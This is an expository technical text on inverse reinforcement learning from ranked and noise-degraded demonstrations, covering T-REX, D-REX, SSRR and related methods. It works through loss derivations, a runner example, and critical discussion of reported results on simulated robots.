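Brown and colleagues designed T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) to learn a reward from a ranking alone. It trains a neural network to give higher total reward to higher-ranked runs, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises the network's output. The network takes only the state as input, so T-REX can use recordings that show how the robot moved but not which torques it applied.

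### The pairwise loss

Let J(τ) be the sum of the rewards that the network gives to the states in trajectory τ. For a pair in which τ_j ranks above τ_i, T-REX models the probability of that order as

P(τ_j better than τ_i) = exp(J(τ_j)) / (exp(J(τ_i)) + exp(J(τ_j)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard 1952 model of paired comparisons. The loss for the pair is −log P, and training minimises the sum of this loss over all pairs.

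Suppose the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse run and 3 for the better one. Then P = e³/(e² + e³), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the network swapped the two returns, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the returns, so 102 and 103 would give the same loss as 2 and 3. The gradient that pushes the two returns apart is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.27 when the order is right and 0.73 when it is wrong, so the network learns most from the pairs it misorders.

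A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. It assigns a probability of one half to either ordering of a pair, which gives a loss of 0.69 per pair. Brown and colleagues point out that a single ranked pair is enough to rule this reward out.

Ziebart and colleagues used the same exponential form for maximum entropy fitting, but the denominator here contains two recorded trajectories instead of every trajectory the robot could produce. This makes the reward much easier to compute, because the program doesn't have to solve a control problem or even run a simulator. In the runner example, maximum entropy fitting led to the wrong conclusion that she disliked any speed missing from the recordings. The pairwise loss doesn't lead to that conclusion, because it has no term for runs that nobody made.

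The loss never reaches zero. A difference of 1 between the two returns gives a loss of 0.31, and a difference of 5 gives 0.007. If the network orders every pair correctly, scaling up its output always lowers the loss, so the size of the learned reward depends partly on when training stops. By contrast, a correctly ordered pair adds nothing to CAIL's outer loss.

### Training on short clips

Nine runs give only 36 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX gets more data by comparing clips from the runs, labeling the clip from the higher-ranked run as better. In the simulated robot tasks, each run lasted 1,000 steps, so each pair of runs contained over 900,000 possible pairs of 50-step clips. Brown and colleagues trained on 5,000 random pairs of clips.

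Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor run can include a good stretch and a good run can include a stumble. As long as most labels are right, the wrong ones shrink the difference in predicted return between two clips but don't reverse it. Suppose that when a clip with a stumble is compared with a steady one, the steady clip comes from the higher-ranked run 85% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the network gives the steady clip a 0.85 probability of being the better one, which means its predicted return is higher by log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7.

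Comparing short clips works well for walking and running because these gaits repeat. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) observes that a short clip from a HalfCheetah or Hopper run can contain the whole motion many times. In a task with stages, two clips may show different stages, so comparing them makes little sense.

### Five networks and a hand-written penalty

T-REX trains five networks, each on its own random pairs, to reduce overfitting. The networks may learn rewards on different scales, so T-REX divides each network's output by that output's standard deviation before averaging the five. The average doesn't show how much the networks disagree. A state that all five score at 1 gets the same reward as a state that four score at 2 and the fifth at −3, although the second state's reward is much less certain.

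The policy is then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the robot experiments, its reward was the five-network average plus the benchmark's own control penalty, a hand-written term that discourages large joint torques. Brown and colleagues found that a policy trained on the penalty alone didn't move forward, so the forward movement must have come from the ranking. Still, the distances they report depend on both the learned reward and the penalty, which is a part of the true reward that the method did not have to learn.

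### The runner under a ranking

For the slow runner, maximum entropy fitting gave the reward R(v) = −4.7(v − 0.8)². This reward scores her runs at 0.4 and 1.2 equally and her run at 0.8 highest, which contradicts the coach's ranking of 1.2 first and 0.4 last. The reward's total loss over the three pairs is 2.22.

Two other rewards satisfy the ranking:

r(v) = v

r(v) = −(v − 1.3)²

With r = v, the three runs score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. With the quadratic reward, they score −0.81, −0.25 and −0.01, which is the same order. The total loss is 1.40 for both rewards, to two decimal places. The losses differ slightly in the third decimal place, but that isn't evidence for either reward, because doubling the quadratic reward would lower its loss to 0.95.

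Under r = v, the runner should next go as fast as she can. Under the quadratic reward, she should work up to 1.3 and stay there, as a doctor might tell a patient to do. Suppose the quadratic reward is the true one, and a program optimises r = v on a robot that can reach a speed of 3. The program then scores −(3 − 1.3)² = −2.89, while the runner's worst attempt scored −0.81. Optimising the learned reward would therefore produce something worse than every demonstration, even though that reward ranked all the demonstrations correctly.

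Any reward of the form −(v − p)² satisfies the ranking if p is above 1.0, the point halfway between her two faster runs. The ranking therefore moves the inferred best speed from exactly 0.8 to somewhere above 1.0. This shows that 0.8 reflected a limitation rather than a preference, but it sets no upper bound on the best speed.

The training procedure then determines which of the rewards that fit the ranking is learned. Suppose the learner again uses the features v and v², with both weights starting at zero. In every pair, the faster run has the larger v and the larger v², so every gradient step raises both weights. The learned reward therefore always favours top speed, although a reward with a negative weight on v² could also fit the ranking. Training a neural network also favours some rewards over others, but which ones is harder to predict.

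Brown and colleagues attribute T-REX's good extrapolation to the large number of pairwise constraints, which make the network less likely to overfit. In the runner's case, more runs below 1.2 would not help distinguish the two rewards, because both would order them identically. The learner needs a run that overshoots, such as one at 1.6. That run ranks first under r = v, but under the quadratic reward it scores −0.09 and ranks between the runs at 0.8 and 1.2. A demonstrator who always falls short would never supply such a run.

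### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on the same poor demonstrations they had given to cloning and GAIL, now ranked by true return. A PPO agent produced these demonstrations during 500 steps of training on the true reward. The table shows distance travelled, with "Achievable" defined as before.

| Task and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by training time | Achievable |
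|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 runs | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 runs | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 runs | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 runs | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
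| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

When runs were ranked by true return, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On Hopper, it came close to the achievable distance twice, once from demonstrations that covered less than a quarter of that distance. GAIL beat the best demonstration only on Hopper.

On HalfCheetah, the reward learned by T-REX improved the demonstrator's way of moving but did not produce a different one. Trained on the worst nine runs, T-REX travelled almost four times as far as the best of them, but only a quarter of the achievable distance. The robot was still crawling in those runs, and the learned policy crawled too, only faster. With the 24-run set, in which the robot had begun to walk upright, T-REX learned a gait that Brown and colleagues describe as near-optimal.

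Ant is the task where T-REX failed. Trained on the worst 40 runs, it travelled 7.3, while the best demonstration travelled 54.6 and cloning that demonstration alone reached 26.6. The 40 runs included far better ones than the 12-run set, but T-REX travelled only 2.4 farther with the larger set. Its success on the 12-run set is also less impressive than it seems, because the 4.9 it travelled was three times the best demonstration's distance but under 3% of what the robot could do.

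To explain the pattern, Brown and colleagues compared the returns predicted by the learned reward with the true returns of many runs, including some much better than any demonstration. The two agreed closely on HalfCheetah and Hopper and less closely on Ant. The comparison used the rewards learned from the smallest sets, so it is only indirect evidence about the failure with 40 runs. It also doesn't show why Ant's reward was harder to learn. The same comparison can't be made on a real task, because it requires the true reward.

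On Hopper, T-REX did worse with the 12-run set than with the 9-run set, although the 12-run set contained a better best run. GAIL reached 11.0 with the same 12 runs, beating T-REX. Each figure in the table averages 25 trials, five from each of five separate PPO training runs. The standard deviation for the 9-run result was 3.2, so chance in training probably accounts for some of the difference.

### When the ranking contains mistakes

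All these rankings were correct, because they came from the simulator. To test how ranking errors affect T-REX, Brown and colleagues took the nine Hopper runs in their true order and repeatedly swapped neighbours at random. They measured the error as the share of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Performance remained good until about 15% of the pairs (five or six) were wrong, then declined gradually.

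Swapping neighbouring runs in a ranking is a mild form of error because it mostly confuses runs of similar quality, and moving a terrible run to the top takes many swaps. The errors also have no common direction. By contrast, a judge who prefers upright movement to a fast crawl would misplace runs consistently, and the network would learn that preference as though it were part of the task. Human rankings introduce errors of this kind, which a later section covers.

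### Using training time as the ranking

People usually get better with practice, so the order of their attempts roughly indicates quality. Brown and colleagues reran the robot experiments with the runs ranked in the order the PPO agent had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The only judgment required was the earlier choice of which runs counted as the worst.

The results, in the fourth column of the table, are about as good as those from the true ranking. Time order did better in four of the eight cases and worse in the other four. It beat the best demonstration in every case except Ant with 40 runs, where the policy barely moved. Brown and colleagues write that it also beat cloning and GAIL in the other seven cases, but their own figures show GAIL ahead on Hopper with 18 runs, at 12.6 against 11.2 for time-ordered T-REX.

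A PPO agent early in training suits this test because it has plenty of room to improve and does so fairly steadily. Once a person has stopped improving, the date of a demonstration is unrelated to its quality. If she tires during a long session, her later runs are worse, and T-REX would learn to favor the runs she made while tired.

### What the size of an improvement reveals

The order of a learner's attempts leaves out how much each one improved on the last, and in which respects. Jacq and colleagues proposed using this information in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). Their method assumes that the learner's policy improves at every update. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, replace this with the assumption that the learner adjusts its policy parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected return most steeply:

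θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t ∇J(θ_t)

Here J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, and α_t is the step size. Such an update can still make performance worse. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is a weighted sum with the same weights. The method, called LOGEL, first applies behavioral cloning to the recordings from each stage of learning to estimate the policy parameters at that stage. It then alternates between fitting the reward weights and fitting the step sizes to best predict how the parameters change from one stage to the next.

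For the runner, this can distinguish r = v from −(v − 1.3)², which a ranking could not. Suppose her three runs come from three stages of training, and her policy is a single number, her usual speed, which rose by 0.4 each time. Under r = v, the gradient is 1 at every speed, so a learner with a constant step size should improve by equal amounts. Under −(v − 1.3)², the gradient falls from 1.8 at a speed of 0.4 to 1.0 at a speed of 0.8, so an improvement of 0.4 should be followed by one of only 0.22. Her equal improvements therefore favour r = v.

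This depends on the constant step size. LOGEL allows a different α for each update, and with values of 0.22 and 0.40 the quadratic reward also predicts the improvements perfectly. A policy with many parameters still gives some information when the step size varies, because the direction of each update depends on how the reward trades one feature against another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. That is reasonable for a program whose settings are public, but not for a person, whose learning rate nobody knows.

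Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on Hopper and on Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target. The learner was a PPO agent, and the observer used updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL recovered a useful reward on both tasks, although a policy trained on it learned more slowly on Reacher. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on Hopper, but the comparison was uneven. For Hopper, LOGEL had to weight only two features, the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action, which are close to the terms in the benchmark's reward. Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn a neural network reward without such features, as T-REX does.

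LOGEL needs a demonstrator that is still improving, rather than the optimal one usually required. An optimal demonstrator has a gradient of zero and makes no updates, so the method has nothing to fit.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can learn about a learner's preferences without knowing its learning rule. The paper first assumes only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can identify the learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good, so an observer cannot distinguish the two cases.

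A learner that keeps trying worse actions reveals more. If it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its current estimate of the reward and that estimate converges to the truth, the observer can infer differences in reward from how often it takes each action. An action taken twice as often as another must be better by log(2)/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this procedure shrinks over time. The observer needs to know β, and the proofs cover finite sets of actions, so they don't carry over directly to a robot with continuous torques. They do suggest that half-trained programs make informative demonstrators because their mistakes distinguish slightly bad behaviour from very bad behaviour.

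### After the reward is learned

T-REX finishes learning its reward function before reinforcement learning begins. The policy may then reach states that no demonstration contains, where the reward network is extrapolating and nothing corrects its errors. More recent work offers several ways to address this.

One approach is to keep asking the judge for feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which amount to a ranking with ties. Its method, R4, draws one run from each rating class, sums the learned reward over each run, and converts the totals to ranks. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. For example, if three runs are rated 1, 2 and 0 and the learned reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change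 in jumps, so R4 uses smoothed ranks, which have a gradient.

A judge giving ratings can call every run bad, which comparisons can't express. R4's loss doesn't use this information, so renaming the classes "good", "better" and "best" would leave the learned reward unchanged. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order, so the runner's two rewards also remain tied.

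R4 did better than an earlier rating method, RbRL, which pulls all the runs in a class towards the same predicted return. With a fixed set of rated runs, R4 learned faster or reached higher final returns on Reacher, HalfCheetah and a double pendulum. In a second set of experiments, the judge also rated the learner's own attempts during training. These experiments compared R4 with RbRL and three methods based on pairwise preferences on six simulated robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than the other methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. In both sets of experiments, the ratings came from the simulator's true reward.

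Rating the learner's own attempts solves the runner's problem, because a coach who wanted a speed of 1.3 would mark the program down as soon as it tried 2. But she would have to be available throughout training, whereas T-REX needs her only once. The online results also don't measure extrapolation, because the reward is never applied to behaviour far beyond what has already been rated.

A program can also revise its reward without asking for more rankings. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations from several people of unknown skill to train a network that estimates how likely each state and action is to be optimal. During reinforcement learning, they alternate between improving the policy and retraining the network on a mixture of demonstrations and the policy's new attempts. They use each demonstrator's identity in place of a ranking, and also ask an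 expert a few questions. The same alternation could in principle apply to a reward learned from rankings.

The opposite approach is to keep the policy close to the recordings. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward with T-REX, uses it to label a large stored collection of runs, and trains a policy on that collection without new attempts. TD3+BC, the training algorithm, favours actions with high estimated value and penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward and how far it can extrapolate.

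The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The "medium" collections come from a half-trained policy, and the "replay" collections contain the data recorded while that policy was being trained. The four columns after cloning all use TD3+BC and differ only in the reward. The rankings came from true returns.

| Collection | Cloning | Constant reward | True reward | TROFI, all runs ranked | TROFI, 5% ranked |
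|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 36.5 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.6 | 26.8 | 48.2 | 43.2 | 55.1 |
| Walker, medium | 11.4 | 50.1 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 19.7 | 24.9 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 34.7 | 31.8 | 44.2 | 39.1 | 37.0 |
| Walker, replay | 8.3 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 52.7 | 40.2 |

The learned reward did nearly as well as the true one on most of these collections and better on Hopper. Ranking only a twentieth of the runs reduced performance only slightly in most cases and improved it in some, which Sestini and colleagues do not explain. Their main comparison reports the best of four ranked fractions for each collection, which makes TROFI look somewhat stronger than it would with any single fraction.

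To explain how a learned reward could beat the true one, Sestini and colleagues compared the value function, the policy's estimate of future reward, with the reward that actually followed. On the medium HalfCheetah collection, the correlation was 0.56 with TROFI's learned reward and 0.14 with the true reward. They conclude that the learned reward was easier to estimate from stored data. A reward can therefore be more useful for training without being closer to what the demonstrator wanted. The Hopper result also calls for some caution, because TD3+BC scored 49.0 on the medium collection with rewards drawn at random. Much of the score there evidently comes from the algorithm and the data rather than the reward.

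Comparing clips becomes a problem again in longer tasks. Crowley and colleagues worked on capture-the-flag between autonomous boats, where an agent may attack, defend, gain ground and lose it again. A 50-step clip of defending can't sensibly be compared with a 50-step clip of attacking. Their method, SPLASH, instead compares whole games, keeping only some of the frames to save computation. It discards any pair in which the higher-ranked game had the lower score or the worse outcome.

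SPLASH also removes a rule that Brown and colleagues had introduced for video games, which required the clip from the better run to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. That rule encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on, which suits games in which the player only makes progress. In capture-the-flag, the reward should fall when a player is losing, so SPLASH adds a term to the training loss that pushes the reward for the final state of a won game above that of the starting states, and the reward for the final state of a lost game below it. Crowley and colleagues report that SPLASH significantly outperformed existing methods in simulation, and they ran the resulting policies on real boats on the Charles River in Boston.

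SPLASH needs a score and a definition of winning, which many tasks lack, but it does not need anyone to rank the games. A program learns to copy the demonstrator, then plays games with a growing share of its choices replaced by random ones. SPLASH ranks the games by that share.

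## Noise injection: making worse attempts on purpose

A program that deliberately worsens a policy by adding noise can rank the resulting runs without human help, because it controls how much noise each run gets. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses this idea in D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), the successor to the same group's T-REX. D-REX starts from unranked demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues describe it as the first method to do much better than a demonstrator without rewards, human preferences or any other side-information.

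### From one recording to a hundred ranked runs

D-REX first trains a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, then runs the clone with noise. At each step, it takes the clone's action with probability 1 − ε and a random action from the allowed range with probability ε. In the robot experiments, where the actions are torque commands, Brown and colleagues trained the clone on a single recording of 1,000 steps. They then made five runs at each of 20 values of ε from 0 to 0.95, for a total of 100 new runs.

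The program ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. Runs at similar noise levels are often about equally good, so it discards any pair of noisy runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. It then trains three reward networks on short clips from the remaining pairs, using T-REX's pairwise loss, and uses PPO to train a policy on the networks' average.

The fitted reward gives positive weight to features that noise makes rarer. If high speed is common in the clean runs and rare in the noisy ones, the reward rises with speed. A feature that is equally common at every noise level doesn't help order the pairs, so it gets little weight. Earlier methods also compared demonstrations with random or disturbed runs, but used one level of noise and features chosen by hand.

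### What the method takes for granted

Brown and colleagues make two assumptions, which they call weak. The clone must do better than a random policy, and adding more noise to it must make it worse.

Both hold for the slow runner if random leg movements make her stagger. Suppose her clone runs at 0.8 with no random movements and at 0.1 when all its movements are random. If speed falls evenly with noise, it runs at 0.45 when half of them are random. D-REX ranks the run at 0.8 first, then 0.45, then 0.1. The reward r(v) = v fits that ranking, and a program that optimised it would run as fast as it could, as she wanted.

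If the same recordings came from the patient whose doctor told her to keep to 0.8, the clone, the random movements and the ranking would be the same. Her true reward, −(v − 0.8)², fits the ranking too, as does any −(v − p)² with p above 0.625. But a learner that starts with zero weights on v and v² would again raise both weights and run at full speed. A coach's ranking of the original three runs required p to be above 1.0, so it could at least separate the patient from the runner, which the noise ranking can't do.

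The noisy runs depend only on the recordings, the robot's physics and a random number generator, so they show what random actions do to the robot but add no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. D-REX connects the runs to her wishes by assuming that, by her own standards, she did better than chance and more randomness always makes the behaviour worse. These assumptions are additional information about the demonstrator, just as a coach's ranking is. They require no extra data collection and are often true, which makes D-REX practical, but the claim that it needs no side-information is too strong.

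The assumptions can also be false. If a random policy picked her speed directly, anywhere from 0 to 2, she would average 1.0, faster than the clone. More noise would then make the runs faster, so D-REX would rank the fastest runs last and learn a reward that favours standing still.

A clone may perform no better than chance even when the demonstrator is good. Crowley and colleagues recorded people winning 47 of 50 games of capture-the-flag against a scripted opponent. A clone trained on their low-level steering commands won 2 of 100. Making that clone worse would have taught the learner very little. A clone that instead chose among seven pre-written manoeuvres, such as "attack" and "guard", won 99 of 100, and SPLASH injects its noise into those choices.

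Brown and colleagues support the second assumption by arguing that noise makes mistakes more frequent. If the clone picks the best action in a fraction β of states, then with noise it does so in about β(1 − ε), which falls as ε rises. They assume a finite list of actions and count mistakes without considering how serious each one is. In continuous control, a clone almost never picks the exact best torque, so β is essentially zero and the number of mistakes is essentially the same at every noise level. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether noise makes a robot perform worse.

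### Results on two robots

The D-REX experiments used two MuJoCo tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with demonstrations from a half-trained PPO agent. The figures are true returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 (208) | 2,700 (692) | 2,072 (1,574) |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 (180) | 85 (86) | 973 (96) |

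The HalfCheetah result is stronger. D-REX scored five times the demonstration's return with little variation between runs, while GAIL and cloning both fell short of the demonstration. The clone D-REX started from scored 304 points less than the demonstrator, although Brown and colleagues write that a clone with little noise usually performs about as well. D-REX still learned a useful reward from it, presumably because random torques performed even worse.

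On Hopper, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77%, but GAIL beat it by 131%. GAIL also beat the Hopper demonstrations in the T-REX experiments. Hopper is a poor test of extrapolation, because plain imitation can more than double the demonstrator's return. The D-REX policy's returns also varied widely, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574 over 20 test runs, so some runs must have been very good and others no better than the demonstrations.

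Brown and colleagues trained each policy three times and reported the best one according to the true reward, which is impossible on a task whose reward is unknown. They did not test D-REX on Ant, the robot on which T-REX had failed. They did test it on seven Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration on all but Pong.

### How performance falls with noise

To check the second assumption, Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's true return against the noise level. On both robots, the return fell almost steadily until it reached that of a random policy. Each point averaged only five runs. The claim is about averages, so individual pairs can still be ranked in the wrong order, but T-REX's loss tolerates a modest share of such errors.

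Chen and colleagues made similar plots for five MuJoCo tasks and five Atari games, and looked at the shape of the fall. It usually followed an S-shaped curve. A little noise did almost no harm, then performance dropped quickly over a middle range, and past a certain level there was nothing left to lose. They describe the curve with a sigmoid that has four parameters:

σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

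Here c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its steepness and y₀ the floor. With c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.4 and y₀ = 0, a clean run scores 982. Adding 10% noise lowers the score only to 953, but 50% noise lowers it to 269.

The sigmoid fitted true returns with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the linear decline in performance that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. However, they produced these curves by adding noise to fully trained policies. A half-trained policy's performance has less room to fall and may already be on the steep part of the curve or near the bottom.

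### SSRR: fitting the curve before the reward

Chen and colleagues built a method around this curve, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR). It first runs AIRL on the poor demonstrations, which gives an initial policy and an initial reward. It then adds noise to the policy, as D-REX does to its clone, and totals the initial reward over each noisy run. Next it fits the sigmoid to those totals, so that each noise level has a single smooth score. Last, it trains a new reward network so that the total over each run matches the score for that run's noise level, by minimising

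(Σ R(s, a) − σ(ε))²

averaged over the runs. A clip gets a proportional share of the score, so 100 steps from a run of 1,000 get a tenth. Reinforcement learning then optimises the new reward.

Because AIRL's reward mostly reflects the demonstrator's habits, SSRR doesn't optimise it directly and uses it only to estimate how quickly quality falls as noise rises. The fitted sigmoid smooths out variation between individual runs and keeps the trend. But that trend still comes from a reward that measures resemblance to the demonstrator, so the curve will have the wrong shape if small departures ruin a task but barely change AIRL's reward. Crowley and colleagues also object that choosing a sigmoid in advance can bias SSRR's estimates of the highest and lowest possible returns.

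AIRL's reward may also be unreliable in the states that a very noisy policy reaches, because its classifier trains only on the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour. Noisy-AIRL therefore adds noise to some of the policy's runs during training, up to 25% of actions. It weights each noisy sample by π(a|s)/π_ε(a|s), the probability of the action under the clean policy divided by its probability under the noisy one. This trains the reward network on disturbed states while the training objective still refers to the clean policy.

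SSRR still assumes that noise makes the policy worse, but it also estimates how much worse, whereas D-REX uses only the ranking. It derives this estimate from the demonstrations using AIRL.

### Does D-REX put the middle run halfway?

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem against D-REX. It concerns three runs with noise levels ε₁ < ε₂ < ε₃ and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. They claim that optimising the pairwise loss gives r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2 whatever the noise levels are. The learned returns would then be evenly spaced for runs at 0%, 1% and 100% noise, just as for runs at 0%, 50% and 100%, which would clearly be wrong.

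Their proof holds r₁ and r₃ fixed and adjusts only r₂. One term of the loss shrinks as r₂ falls further below r₁ and another shrinks as r₂ rises further above r₃, so the loss is smallest when r₂ is exactly halfway between them. The algebra is correct, but D-REX doesn't hold the outer returns fixed. When all three can move, no finite returns minimize the loss, because spreading correctly ordered returns further apart always lowers it. Returns of 10, 9 and −10 have a total loss of 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the evenly spaced returns 1, 0 and −1.

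Training would still space the three returns evenly if it could adjust each one independently. Starting from three equal values, gradient descent would raise the first, lower the third and leave the second in the middle. But in D-REX, a network computes each return by adding up rewards for states, and a run with 1% noise passes through almost the same states as a run with none. At 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the runner's clone has speeds of 0.8, 0.793 and 0.1. Any reward proportional to speed therefore correctly places the middle run's return 99% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

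The example also fails under the rule about pairs, because D-REX would discard the comparison between 0% and 1% noise and compare each of those runs only with the one at 100%. The loss would then raise the scores of both runs equally.

A milder version of the objection still holds. Noise leaves traces, such as jerky movement, that a network can use to tell the noise levels apart. The pairwise loss doesn't account for the possibility that going from 0% to 30% noise matters much less than going from 30% to 60%, so a network that relies on these traces could get the cost differences between runs wrong.

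### How much SSRR improves on D-REX

Chen and colleagues tested D-REX and SSRR on three robots, and gave both methods the same noisy runs from three sources: Noisy-AIRL, ordinary AIRL and a behavioural clone. D-REX as published uses the clone, and SSRR as proposed uses Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials.

| Task | Noisy-AIRL: SSRR | Noisy-AIRL: D-REX | AIRL: SSRR | AIRL: D-REX | Clone: SSRR | Clone: D-REX |
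|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | 0.813 | 0.797 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.615 | 0.335 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

The paper's introduction gives D-REX's correlation on Hopper as 0.797, but in the table that figure is for D-REX with AIRL's runs. D-REX showed no correlation when it used its own cloned policy.

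On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the source of the noisy runs mattered at least as much as the loss. Given the same runs, SSRR and D-REX were never more than 0.08 apart there, while replacing the clone with Noisy-AIRL raised both from about zero to about 0.9 on Hopper. On Ant, however, SSRR reached 0.970 with Noisy-AIRL's runs and D-REX only 0.199, which is the best evidence that fitting the curve can help. D-REX did better on Ant with the clone's runs, and Chen and colleagues suggest that those runs may happen to suit its loss.

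The learned policies had these true returns:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots, and SSRR beat D-REX by a wide margin each time. These are best-case results, because Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that again requires knowing the true reward. They did this for both methods, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a user on a real task could not choose this way. They also tested SSRR on a table-tennis robot, using human demonstrations.

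### When noise spoils the wrong thing

A learner can use injected noise to learn only about the parts of a task that the noise affects. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives the example of a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration. Random actions during those seconds do little harm, while the same number during a delicate manoeuvre could ruin the run. Two runs with equal noise can therefore differ greatly in quality.

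Random actions also can't produce the worst behaviour. A HalfCheetah with random torques stays roughly where it is, whereas a policy that ran steadily backwards would score far lower. The noisy runs only cover the range from poor running to no running, so the learned reward for running backwards is an extrapolation.

Noise can also make attempts worse for reasons unrelated to the goal. Random torques make an arm shake, and if it is carrying a full cup to a table, the drink spills. The ranking correctly places these shaky runs last. But a reward that only penalises shaking fits the ranking as well as one that is higher when the cup is delivered, and an arm that held the cup perfectly still would score very well under the shaking penalty.

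Something similar happened on the Atari games, where Brown and colleagues found that the learned function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and accumulated this reward. They solved the problem by adding runs in which the player did nothing and ranking them below all other runs, though they acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward. SPLASH uses the same fix.

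Hopper has a related problem. In the standard benchmark, a run ends when the robot falls, and a noisier robot falls sooner. A reward of +1 for every step would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the true return, even though it doesn't measure hopping. Chen and colleagues turned off this termination rule for Hopper and Ant when they tested SSRR. If the D-REX experiments kept the rule, the close match between predicted and true returns on Hopper is weak evidence that the learned reward captured the task. Brown and colleagues reported a comparison between D-REX and a reward of +1 per step only for Atari, where D-REX did better on every game except Pong.

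To avoid depending on random actions, Chen and colleagues proposed S3RR, which produces worse policies by restricting the imitation learning. It trains AIRL several times with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty that pushes most of the policy network's weights towards zero. The rest follows SSRR, with the severity of the restriction replacing the noise level. Each level requires a separate AIRL training run, so S3RR needs much more computation than SSRR.

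| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy | Ant correlation | Ant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | | 1,246 | | 1,559 |

Sparser weights gave a score on HalfCheetah more than six times that of the best demonstration. On Ant, all three versions of S3RR scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. The SSRR figures match those in the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison between the two methods is only rough.

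A high correlation did not guarantee a good policy. With fewer demonstrations, the learned reward for Ant had a correlation of 0.941, but the policy scored 956. The standard Ant reward gives one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about the same, and the policy may have learned to do little more than stay upright. Correlation is measured on existing runs, while reinforcement learning searches for new runs that the learned reward rates highly.

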